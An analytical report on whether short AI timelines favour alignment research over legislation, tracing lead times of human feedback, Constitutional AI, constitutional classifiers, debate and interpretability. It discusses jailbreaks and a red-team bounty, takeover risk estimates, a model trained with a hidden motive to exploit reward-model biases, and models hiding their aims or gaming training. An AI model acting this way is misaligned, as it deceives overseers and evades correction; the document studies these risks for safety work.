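# Do short AI timelines count against technical alignment research as much as against legislation?

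## The argument from short timelines, and how to test it

Technical alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and how to check whether they do. It produces methods such as training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, or examining a model's inner workings for signs of deception. AI governance, the other main approach to the dangers of AI, consists of the laws, agency rules, international agreements and company policies that constrain how people build and use the technology. It therefore includes measures that need no legislation, such as a company's promise to test every model for dangerous abilities before release.

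Whether technical alignment research or legislation deserves more effort depends partly on when very capable AI will arrive. People in the field call their estimates of that date "timelines". Someone with short timelines thinks AI able to do the work of top human researchers will probably arrive within a few years. The time left before then is the window, and work has to take effect within it to matter. The threshold is the ability to do research because AI systems with that ability can help build their successors, and progress may then become too fast for people to correct mistakes as they appear.

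Some people move from a short window to a conclusion about what to work on:

1. The window is short, perhaps three years.
2. Laws take years to get from proposal to binding duty.
3. A law proposed now will therefore probably come too late.
4. People who want to reduce the danger should therefore work on technical alignment research.

The conclusion about laws follows well enough, but the advice to do research does not, because the list doesn't include how long research takes. The argument also needs the premise that alignment research begun now will reach deployed models sooner than a law proposed now will bind the companies that make them. This is far from obvious, since research needs trained people, methods that work outside a first demonstration, and companies willing to adopt them. If all that takes five years and a law takes three, the same reasoning favors working on legislation instead.

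People who start from short timelines have reached different conclusions. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), an article for the legal site Lawfare, responds to a manifesto in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) by 2027. Kannegieter wrote that three years would be too short to develop enough new safety solutions, while a decade would allow progress on both technical alignment and trust between governments. Kannegieter did not believe the three-year forecast, for reasons that later progress has weakened. One was that the best AI score on a set of abstract puzzles called ARC was 43 percent in July 2024, but by February 2026 a Google model was scoring about 85 percent on a harder successor. This progress doesn't undermine the claim that three years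 would be too short for safety work, but the article doesn't support that claim, since it never examines how long a safety method takes to develop.

The newer ARC score comes from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND. The researchers also concede that under the shortest credible timelines, many of the research investments and institutional preparations they discuss would not mature in time. Some leaders of AI companies put AGI one to four years away, and the researchers see this as a reason to start at once and favor work that can be done quickly. Early in 2025, people working on AI risk expressed a similar view, that plans needing several years should be discounted, which means many governance plans and probably some technical ones.

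Others think short timelines count more against alignment research, which they believe has little chance of succeeding in the time left, so they want governments to halt the development of AI that surpasses humans. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had long worked on alignment theory, changed its strategy along these lines. Supporters of a halt argue that governments regularly ban things, whereas aligning such AI would require a series of scientific breakthroughs in a young field. Opponents doubt that rival powers would keep to a ban, and a treaty would also take time to negotiate.

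Some people expected AGI soon and thought alignment research would succeed in time. Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind and has led its AGI safety team, once gave a 70 percent chance that researchers would solve the alignment problem by 2028, according to a profile in TIME. That forecast is now old and its deadline is close.

### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

Legg's AGI forecasts depend heavily on the definition. He defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can handle the mental tasks most people typically perform, and "full AGI" as one that covers the whole range of human cognition, up to developing new scientific theories or composing symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reported even odds of minimal AGI by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later. AI that does the work of top researchers is nearer to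 full AGI, which would arrive between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrived in 2028, so the window is longer than the 2028 date suggests.

OpenAI's target is closer to the event that closes the window. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reported that the company's chief executive planned for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, then an AI that handles entire research projects by itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that, by the company's own measurements, it had met the intern goal with a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company also reported strong progress toward an automated researcher by March 2028, about fifteen months from early December 2026. Fortune (2026) explained that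 this system could set its own research questions. A company's target doesn't tell us how likely it is to be met, and OpenAI has commercial reasons to sound confident.

Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, has narrowed an earlier forecast and now expects AGI, meaning human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years.

The starkest warning came in November from Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the training of models on human ratings. Christiano had joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September, according to *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026). In a public lecture in Toronto, quoted at length in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano spoke of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. A takeover here means that AI systems pursue goals of their own and people who want to stop them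 are as powerless as a private citizen facing the US military. Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible. This forecast of disaster combines a view about when powerful AI will arrive with a view about whether people will control it. Days later, Christiano gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a separate estimate for part of the timing, perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

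*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher whose median date for full automation is 2040. Their main disagreement is about what Erdil calls a software-only singularity, in which AI systems find ways to get more out of a fixed stock of chips and data, the better systems find further improvements, and the loop runs long enough to fit something like ten years of progress into six months. Kokotajlo puts the chance of this happening within three years at more than 50 percent. Erdil puts it at 10 to 20 percent, so even someone with a 2040 median leaves a real chance of a very short window.

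Surveys of AI researchers give even later dates. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey with a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, thirteen years earlier than the median in a survey the year before. The same respondents put the full automation of labor at 2116, which is hard to reconcile with 2047 and suggests that their answers depended heavily on how the question was worded.

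In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous eighteen months and found that almost every group had expected slower progress than occurred. Forecasters with strong records in geopolitics underestimated it most. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and things they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. These results are a reason to give the early dates more weight than a skeptic would have given them in 2024, but not to pick a particular year. As Sarma and colleagues point out, doing well on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about AGI, and nobody has a track record on an event that has not happened, so a plan for 2027 has to work across windows of very different lengths.

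### Lead time, and a simple model

Research and law can be compared by lead time. For research, this is the time from the first paper on a method to the method's use in a company's deployed model. For law, it is the time from the first bill or proposal to a binding duty.

Both measures leave out the groundwork. Other researchers spend years developing the tools that a first paper uses, and its authors spend years learning the field. A first bill follows failed drafts, hearings and the slow work of persuading legislators that a problem exists. A lead time of two years therefore does not mean that a group starting from nothing could do the same in two years.

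The end points also differ in a way that makes research look faster. A method counts as having arrived once one company uses it in one model, even if every competitor ignores it, whereas a binding duty applies to every company the law covers. However, a duty may bind for years before any agency enforces it, which makes legislation look faster too. Neither end point shows whether the work was good enough, since a method can reach every chatbot on the market and still fail on more capable systems.

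With those warnings, a small model shows what a shorter window does to work of different lengths. The numbers in it are illustrations, not estimates for any real project. Suppose that AI able to do top researchers' work has the same chance of arriving in each year, given that it has not arrived already, and that the median wait is *M* years. After *M* years the chance that it still has not arrived is one half, after 2*M* years one quarter, and after *t* years 2^(−*t*/*M*). Work with a lead time of *L* years finishes in time if the AI has not arrived by year *L*, so its chance of finishing in time is

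2^(−*L*/*M*).

Here is what happens when the median falls from ten years to three:

| Lead time of the work | Chance of finishing in time, median of 10 years | Chance of finishing in time, median of 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 93% | 79% |
| 3 years | 81% | 50% |
| 5 years | 71% | 31% |

The change in the median multiplies the chance by about 0.85 for every year of lead time, so work that takes a year loses about 15% of its chance and work that takes five years loses more than half. The formula doesn't depend on whether the work is technical, so a five-year research program and a five-year treaty negotiation lose the same share.

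The formula also implies that a shorter window favors research when research takes less time than legislation. If a law takes two years longer than a research project, the project is 1.15 times as likely as the law to finish in time under a ten-year median, and 1.59 times as likely under a three-year median. If the law, once in force, would do 1.3 times as much good as the project, the law has the higher expected benefit under the ten-year median, and the project does under the three-year median. A shorter window can therefore be a reason to move from legislation to research, but if the lead times were swapped, it would be a reason to move the other way. The argument depends on how long each kind of work takes, which is on record for at least some methods and some laws.

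How much short timelines count against a project also depends on how far along it is. A five-year project that is already three years old has two years left, so with a three-year median its chance of finishing in time is 63 percent, twice that of a similar project starting today. Short timelines therefore count most against new work, such as the research of a student who has yet to learn the field or a bill that has no sponsor. They count much less against a method that needs only a final round of engineering, or a law that has passed but not yet taken effect.

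### Sorting by timing instead of by field

The RAND report sorts policies by their sensitivity to timelines, which is close to what the formula recommends. Some investments are worthwhile whether transformative AI comes in 2030, in 2050 or by some quite different technical route. For governments, these include technical expertise, forums for international coordination and the ability to evaluate AI systems. For AI companies, they include safety research and evaluation capacity. Other policies make sense only on a particular view of the date, such as strict near-term safety requirements if AI is coming soon, or a wait-and-see approach to job losses if it is not.

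Both technical and governance work appear in the group that is useful regardless of when powerful AI arrives, so the sorting doesn't support a general preference for research. If strict safety rules are justified only when powerful AI is near, then short timelines are a reason to want them, whereas the argument at the start of this section treats short timelines as a reason to give up on them. Both can be right, because a rule may be worth having only if AI arrives within three years and yet be impossible to pass in that time. Discussions of what short timelines "favor" tend to confuse how much a measure is needed with how long it takes.

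Another weakness of the sorting is that a policy that does well in 2030 and in 2050 may still be useless in 2028. Research programs take years to mature, as Sarma and colleagues note, and specialists take years to train. Some of the investments they call robust are therefore unlikely to help within one to three years.

### What the model leaves out

Apart from the constant yearly chance, the formula rests on three assumptions, and each of them is false in some cases.

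The argument treats lead times as fixed, but people hurry when they believe they are short of time. After a disaster, a legislature can pass in weeks a bill that sat in committee for years, and a company that badly wants a safety method can put many engineers on it. How far this helps depends on how much of the work is serial, meaning that each step has to wait for the one before. Ten teams can test ten versions of a method at once, but they cannot study how a model behaves after a year of use until the year has passed. AI agents that do research might shorten some steps but not others. So for any past case, one needs to know both how long the work took and what could have shortened it.

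The formula also gives unfinished work no value. That fits a bill better than most research, since a bill that dies in committee binds nobody, while a partly understood technique may already catch some failures. Someone who favors research can therefore reasonably argue that it need not finish sooner than legislation if it is more useful along the way. But a pending bill can also have effects if companies start writing safety policies in expectation of it. Anyone testing the argument has to check, case by case, what people could use before the work was complete.

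Last, the formula assumes that the work does not change the window. Slowing AI development, for instance through a pause or limits on computing power, is meant to lengthen it. Suppose that governments manage to slow AI after one year, so that from then on the median wait is ten years. The five-year project that has a 31 percent chance of finishing in time when the median is three years would then have about a 60 percent chance, even allowing for the risk that the AI arrives in the first year. The example assumes that the slowdown happens, which is the hard part, but it shows how a fast governance measure could help slow research more than extra researchers would. Christiano and Kokotajlo both have very short timelines, and both want AI companies to slow down. Christiano would have them pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.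 He also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. In Patel's summary, the remaining hope is that AI systems will work out the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving.

Technical work can shorten the time available. Some critics of alignment research think it has mainly brought powerful AI closer so far, because a model that follows instructions is also a better product. OpenAI wants its automated researcher to advance both deep learning and alignment, but warns against assuming that alignment will keep pace. If such a system speeds up both equally, alignment research will get done sooner but will also be needed sooner.

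## From research paper to product: human feedback, constitutions and safety classifiers

AI companies have taken several alignment methods from a first paper into a product, so we know how long it took. The best known, reinforcement learning from human feedback, took more than five years to reach ChatGPT. Two later methods from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took about three and four months. A fourth method, debate, dates from 2018, and seven years later experts still knew of no leading model trained with it. How much short timelines count against alignment research depends on which of these cases new work will resemble.

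### Human feedback, 2017 to 2022

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts itself to earn more of it. Someone has to write the rule that computes the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. It is hard to write a formula for a good backflip, although most people can recognize one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, dealt with this by learning the reward from people's choices. The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind and included Shane Legg. Its method ran as a loop:

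1. The program plays a video game or controls a simulated robot, and software picks out pairs of clips one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches each pair and chooses the better clip.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to score clips so that the scores predict the person's choices.
4. The program trains to earn high scores from the reward model, and its new behavior supplies fresh clips for the person to compare.

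If the reward model gives clips A and B the total scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), its predicted chance that a person prefers A is

*e*^(*r*(A)) / (*e*^(*r*(A)) + *e*^(*r*(B))).

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes a method that asks people to choose between pairs of video clips of an agent's behavior and trains a model to score the clips from those choices. If clips A and B have equal scores, the model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that people will choose A 73 percent of the time. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips. The method already worked in 2017, but only on Atari games and simulated robots.

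Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried it on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. People now compared pieces of text, four at a time. The researchers also subtracted a penalty from the reward, so that the model trained to maximize

*r* − *β* log(*π*/*ρ*),

where *π* is the probability that the model being trained gives to a piece of text, *ρ* is the probability that the original model gave to it, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model close to normal language. Without it, a model that was supposed to sound positive wrote gibberish such as "instantly easily easily easily", which scored well.

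The results were mixed. With 5,000 comparisons, the model learned to continue a story in a cheerful style. With 60,000, it learned to summarize, but mostly by copying. In its summaries of news articles, 98 percent of the sentences came straight from the text. The hired raters, called labelers, preferred these summaries to ones written by people, perhaps because a copied sentence is easy to check. The researchers agreed with the labelers on the best of four texts only about 40 percent of the time, where guessing would give 25 percent, and with one another about 60 percent of the time. They concluded that the poor quality of the comparisons was limiting the method.

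In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that a program could go wrong if people made all their comparisons at the start of training. One such program learned to keep the ball in play in Pong but not to score. Ziegler and colleagues therefore collected comparisons throughout training, which made the software hard to debug and let a careless labeler's answers into the training before anyone noticed. One night a coding error reversed the reward, and by morning the model was writing only the kind of text labelers had been told to rate lowest.

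Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, fixed much of this by sending out comparisons in large batches and working closely with the labelers, answering their questions in a shared chat room. Labelers now agreed with researchers on 77 percent of two-way choices, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. People preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times the size that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

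By then OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, a much larger language model that often ignored what users asked for. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of them from customers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model that scored answers. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to give answers that scored highly. Contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

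The date the method reached a product is somewhat unclear. OpenAI had offered an early InstructGPT since January 2021, but had trained it only on the contractors' written answers. A year later, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT models were now the default for customers, and called this the first use of the company's alignment research in its product. According to a footnote, these models used a "slightly different training method". OpenAI later explained that they had learned to imitate human-written answers and the model answers that labelers rated highest, so their training did not include reinforcement learning.

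OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with the full loop of ranked answers, a reward model and reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* reproduced a post from 30 November 2022 in which Sam Altman promoted it. The lead time was therefore five years and five months, or four years and seven months if the January 2022 models count.

Researchers probably spent much of that time waiting for better language models. GPT-2 had at most 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 did not exist until 2020, and more alignment researchers would not have produced it sooner. The work on comparisons also happened in sequence, since each team corrected a fault the previous team had discovered. A team that had started with batches and well-trained labelers might have saved up to a year, the gap between the 2019 and 2020 papers. Customers got part of the method earlier,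 since the version trained only on written answers was in use almost two years before ChatGPT.

### Constitutional AI

Human feedback requires people to read and rank many answers, including answers to requests for harmful help. In December 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for having a model do much of this work. They called it Constitutional AI, after the written list of principles, or constitution, that guides it. First, a model answers harmful requests, criticizes each answer against one of the principles, and rewrites it. The researchers train the model to imitate the rewritten answers. Then the model produces pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. These choices are used to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, just as human choices were before. In the original work, people still made the comparisons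 about helpfulness.

Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, three months after the Constitutional AI paper. The short gap is less surprising given that Constitutional AI changed only where the comparisons came from, and the rest of the training loop was more than five years old.

Other companies seem to have followed. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) lists Constitutional AI among the methods now common at the leading developers. But the details are hard to check from outside. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) points out that the public does not know whether OpenAI's models learn from AI feedback.

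### Constitutional classifiers

People keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give harmful help despite this kind of training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) left the model unchanged and added two more, one to screen what users type and one to screen the answers. They wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons.

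They again began with a constitution, this time a list of permitted and forbidden topics. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, but obtaining restricted chemicals is not. A language model that had not learned to refuse wrote many questions and answers on both kinds of topic. The researchers varied these by translating and rephrasing them, added ordinary harmless conversations, and trained the classifiers on the result. The answer classifier updates its estimate of how likely the complete answer is to be harmful with every token (a word or part of a word). The system cuts the answer off once this estimate passes a threshold.

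Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had obtained all ten answers at even half the detail an unprotected model would give, though some partly succeeded. But the prototype also refused many harmless requests, so the researchers built a better version and tested it automatically. With it, the system refused over 95 percent of attempted jailbreaks, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary users' requests and needed 23.7 percent more computing power to run. The paper doesn't show a single system both withstanding human attackers and rarely refusing harmless requests, because the human attackers faced the prototype and the low refusal rate was measured on its successor.

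Anthropic began using classifiers of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, about four months after the paper. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) presents a stronger design that uses less compute. Its answer classifier also processes the conversation that led to the answer, which makes harmful content harder to disguise. Checks that need more compute now run only on material that a lighter check has flagged, and some checks use probes of the model's internal activity, a technique from interpretability research. OpenAI also has a tiered system, in which a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology.

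### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI safety via debate in 2018, for questions that people cannot judge unaided. Two AI systems of similar ability defend different answers and attack each other's arguments. A person decides who won, and training rewards the winner. Researchers hope that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one when a capable opponent is looking for the mistake. In many versions, the debaters narrow their disagreement step by step, so the judge has to settle only the final point.

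On paper the idea is powerful. With unlimited computing power and perfect play, two debaters could guide a judge of limited means to the right answer on any problem in a vast class called NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions would take exponentially long to check directly. Real debaters have limits, and researchers do not know whether the result survives them. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to prove before relying on the method, and two of the gaps are serious:

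- A dishonest debater can build an argument with a flaw that neither side could find in any feasible amount of time. The honest debater then cannot refute it. The researchers have a new form of debate that they believe avoids this, under some assumptions.
- A model might avoid trying certain winning strategies during training because it does not want the training to reinforce them. Nobody yet knows how to rule this out.

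In experiments, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but this result has not carried over to debaters with little or no such advantage. Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, did not think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument from debate. In October 2025, Dung and Mai knew of no one who had built debate into a state-of-the-art language model.

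Debate also had to wait for better language models. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues did not expect the models of the time to be ready for it. By 2025, models could argue well enough, and most of the open problems concerned whether training would make them honest.

### Have lead times fallen from years to months?

| Method | First paper | Production use | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | June 2017 | January 2022 (without reinforcement learning); November 2022 (ChatGPT) | 4 years 7 months; 5 years 5 months |
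| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | March 2023 (Claude) | 3 months |
| Constitutional classifiers | January 2025 | May 2025 (Claude Opus 4) | 4 months |
| Debate | 2018 | None known to Dung and Mai in October 2025 | More than 7 years so far |

If timelines are short, with a median wait of three years, the formula in the previous section gives a four-month project a 93 percent chance of finishing in time, compared with 29 percent for a project that takes as long as human feedback took to reach ChatGPT.

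The first three rows don't show that new alignment methods now need only months, partly because the lead times are counted from publication. Companies often publish a method when it is nearly ready for use, or later. OpenAI made InstructGPT its default in January 2022 and published the full paper in March, so counting InstructGPT as a new method would give a negative lead time. The four months for Sharma and colleagues leave out the time they spent before publication trying out a simpler kind of classifier with outside partners, running the prize competition and building a second version.

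The fast methods also relied on years of earlier work. Constitutional AI needed the human-feedback loop, and the classifiers needed language models good enough to write their training examples. Some of the researchers had long experience too. Jan Leike, for example, co-wrote the 2017 paper, the InstructGPT paper and the classifiers paper.

Anthropic invented the two fast methods and used them itself, so it didn't have to persuade another company to adopt them. Its researchers could test classifiers on its own models and measure how often the classifiers would refuse its customers' requests. Inventing the methods in-house surely helped, but that isn't enough by itself to make adoption fast. OpenAI helped to invent human feedback and still needed more than four years to use it in a product. Debate also came from inside OpenAI, where all three of its inventors worked in 2018.

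Three successes are also a poor sample, since they were chosen because they reached products, and most published methods never will.

### Who pays for a safety method

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is what a company gives up to make a model safer, whether money, computing power or performance. Ouyang and colleagues warned that companies might not adopt a technique with a high tax, and theirs had a low one. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations per second). At first the training made the model worse at some standard tests, but the team removed most of this loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text. Customers also preferred the result, so OpenAI would have had good commercial reasons to use human feedback even if nobody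 there had cared about alignment.

Tice and colleagues make the same argument about safety training in general. They think companies are more likely to adopt a method that is easy to add to their existing training and does little damage to a model's abilities. They don't measure adoption, so this is informed opinion, though it fits the cases here.

Their own method is designed to be cheap. Language models first learn from large amounts of text, including stories and articles about AI systems that turn against people. The team trained small models on ordinary text plus about 1 percent of artificial documents in which AI systems behave well when much is at stake. Adding these documents cut how often the models chose a bad action over a good one from 45 to 9 percent, and from 40 to 6 percent on questions whose scenarios the documents had not covered. Average scores on seven tests of general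 ability dropped by 2 to 4 points. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of this training gave most of the benefit, so a company could try the method on a model it has nearly finished. A company would want more evidence, though, because the tests used simple two-way questions and models far smaller than the leading ones. The team works outside the big AI companies, so if one of them adopts the method quickly, that would suggest that low cost matters more than in-house development.

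The classifiers fit this pattern less well. They added almost a quarter to the cost of running a model and gave ordinary users no noticeable benefit. Anthropic developed them because of a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for dealing with dangerous abilities in its models. This governance measure created demand for a method that might otherwise have looked too expensive. An accident can also create demand, as when OpenAI extended the monitoring of its agents after July 2026. So technical research and governance don't always compete for the same limited time. A rule requiring companies to meet a safety standard could shorten the last stage of research, between when a method works and when a company wants to use it.

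The preference for cheap methods has a drawback. Dung and Mai compared the conditions under which seven alignment techniques might fail, and found that the cheap ones, including human feedback and AI feedback, shared almost all their weak points. For example, all the cheap ones could fail if a model learned early in training to hide its real aims. The two techniques with the fewest weak points were expensive. One, Scientist AI, is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own, and it would probably be less capable than the models companies now sell.

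Their analysis rests on judgment rather than experiments, but simple arithmetic illustrates the worry behind it. If ten safety methods each fail 10 percent of the time, independently, all ten fail at once in one of every ten billion cases. If they all fail under the same conditions, they fail together 10 percent of the time, and the last nine add no protection. A company that quickly adopts several cheap methods may be closer to the second case.

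### Systems that people cannot check

Human feedback works only as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. The copied summaries of 2019 were an early and harmless failure of this kind, since labelers rewarded what was easy to check. Ouyang and colleagues accepted that improving current models did not directly address the problems of superhuman ones, but they defended their approach because it gave quick and clear evidence of what worked.

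Methods for more capable systems would lack much of that evidence. OpenAI could find out whether people liked InstructGPT by asking them, but asking people can't show whether debate makes a system honest about questions that no person can answer. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as judges who are denied some of the facts, and argue that the result will hold for real cases. This is one reason to expect such methods to take longer than the classifiers did.

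There are also reasons for hope. A company that sells AI for work its own staff cannot check will need some way to reward correct answers, so methods like debate become more commercially useful as AI improves. Debate might also be cheap. Dung and Mai suggest that AI judges could replace people, or that a small amount of debate might be enough. Buhl and colleagues think steady progress is possible and would be useful even if AI systems end up doing most alignment research, because people could better assess those systems' proposals.

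Buhl and colleagues designed their argument for an AI agent that works inside a company on research tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. OpenAI's research assistant is already close to that level. If OpenAI meets its March 2028 target for an automated researcher, anyone who wants to train that system by debate has only about fifteen months to solve the remaining problems. OpenAI's researchers needed a year, between 2019 and 2020, to get from unreliable comparisons of summaries to reliable ones.

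## Interpretability: a research agenda that took years to mature

When people cannot judge a system's answers, they may still be able to check the system by looking inside it. A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of calculation to produce an answer. Whoever runs the network can print out all these numbers, but the printout explains very little because nobody chose what each number would represent; that emerged during training. Interpretability research tries to work out what the activations represent and how the network uses them. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks.

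This would help most with models that deceive people. Dario Amodei, who helped invent the alignment method called debate and now runs Anthropic, compared looking for deception by talking to a model with asking someone whether they are a terrorist in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). The answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it.

### From neurons to features

Amodei, who took part in the field's history, writes that researchers mostly studied image-recognition networks between 2014 and 2020. During that period Chris Olah, at Google and later OpenAI, began one of the first systematic attempts to explain such a network piece by piece. Some neurons, each of which produces one number in a layer, responded to a single recognizable thing, such as a wheel or a car. Researchers could also trace the connections between neurons. For example, the car neuron drew on wheel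 neurons that were active underneath the car, along with other visual clues. Researchers call a connected group like this a circuit.

Olah and Amodei then left to start Anthropic, and in 2021 they turned to language models. Their team soon found circuits for copying text and continuing patterns, but most neurons made no sense on their own because each responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. The team explained this with superposition, the idea that a network can hold more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them.

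Suppose a network has two neurons and must represent three subjects: cats, taxes and Tuesdays. It can represent cats by the activations (1, 0), taxes by (−0.5, 0.87) and Tuesdays by (−0.5, −0.87), which are three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. As long as the subjects rarely come up together, the rest of the network can distinguish them. But a researcher who watches only the first neuron will see it react to all three.

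Superposition held up progress until about 2023, when Anthropic and others began to use sparse autoencoders, an existing technique from signal processing. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of features, each of which should stand for one concept. It takes a list of activations *x*, computes a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, and tries to rebuild the original list from them:

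*f* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*), *x̂* = *Vf* + *c*.

Here *x̂* is the rebuilt list. Training adjusts the numbers in *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* to make this total as small as possible over a huge number of examples:

|*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …).

The first part measures the error in rebuilding the activations. The rest penalizes the use of features, with a weight set by *λ*, so the autoencoder does best when it rebuilds each list of activations from only a few features. In the example above, it would ideally learn three features, one for each subject. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers look at the passages of text that activate it most, or have another language model do this.

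The features were often surprisingly subtle. One stood for hedging or hesitating, another for genres of music that express discontent. In 2024 Anthropic scaled the method up to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and found more than 30 million features. Amodei suspects that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, Anthropic had found about 3 percent of them at most. Researchers could also turn a feature up or down. When they turned up the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

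By early 2025 the team could trace how some features in a model activated others. When someone asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, which together with the feature for "capital" activated one for Austin. The team had found only a small number of these circuits, by hand, and expected a model to contain millions.

### A blind audit in March 2025

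Anthropic tested whether interpretability could help people find a fault they did not know about, because knowing a model's features does not by itself make the model safer. Samuel Marks and colleagues published the experiment in March 2025. They trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents that described dozens of supposed biases in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those biases. The resulting model had one hidden motive, to please reward models, which produced many odd habits. For example, it put chocolate into every recipe and broke the usual conventions for writing code.

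Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the motive. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and conversations designed to reveal it. The fourth team, which could talk to the model but could not examine its activations or training data, failed to find the motive.

The result is weaker evidence for interpretability than it first appears. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda (who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team), Engels and colleagues admired the experiment but pointed out that the data included some obviously suspicious documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a clever text search. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also says the interpretability tools worked by helping people trace the odd habits back to the training data. If a model became deceptive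 by accident, its training data might contain no such documents.

### Amodei's race against powerful AI

A month after the experiment, Amodei wrote that the field was close to a breakthrough but might still be too late. He hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI that would very probably catch faults such as tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but Amodei would bet strongly only on having the scan in 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035. The goal and the bet can both be sincere, since most problems in the models of 2027 may be easier to find than problems in very advanced AI, and companies set goals they are not sure of reaching. But Amodei also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist in 2026 or 2027. On those dates, the scan could come three to nine years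 after the systems that most needed it.

Amodei argued that the research is still worth doing because the race is not all-or-nothing, and every advance makes it easier to find some problems. He made three proposals for closing the gap, two of which are governance measures.

The technical proposal was that more people should work on interpretability, including Anthropic's competitors, academics and neuroscientists. He thought it was an ideal time to join because the work on circuits had opened up many directions that people could pursue in parallel. If he was right, less of the remaining work had to be done in sequence than before, and extra researchers could have helped finish it sooner.

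He also wanted governments to make AI companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed requiring the scans themselves, since the methods were so immature that it wasn't clear what a law should specify. Slow research also holds up legislation here, because lawmakers cannot write a useful audit requirement until researchers have an audit that works.

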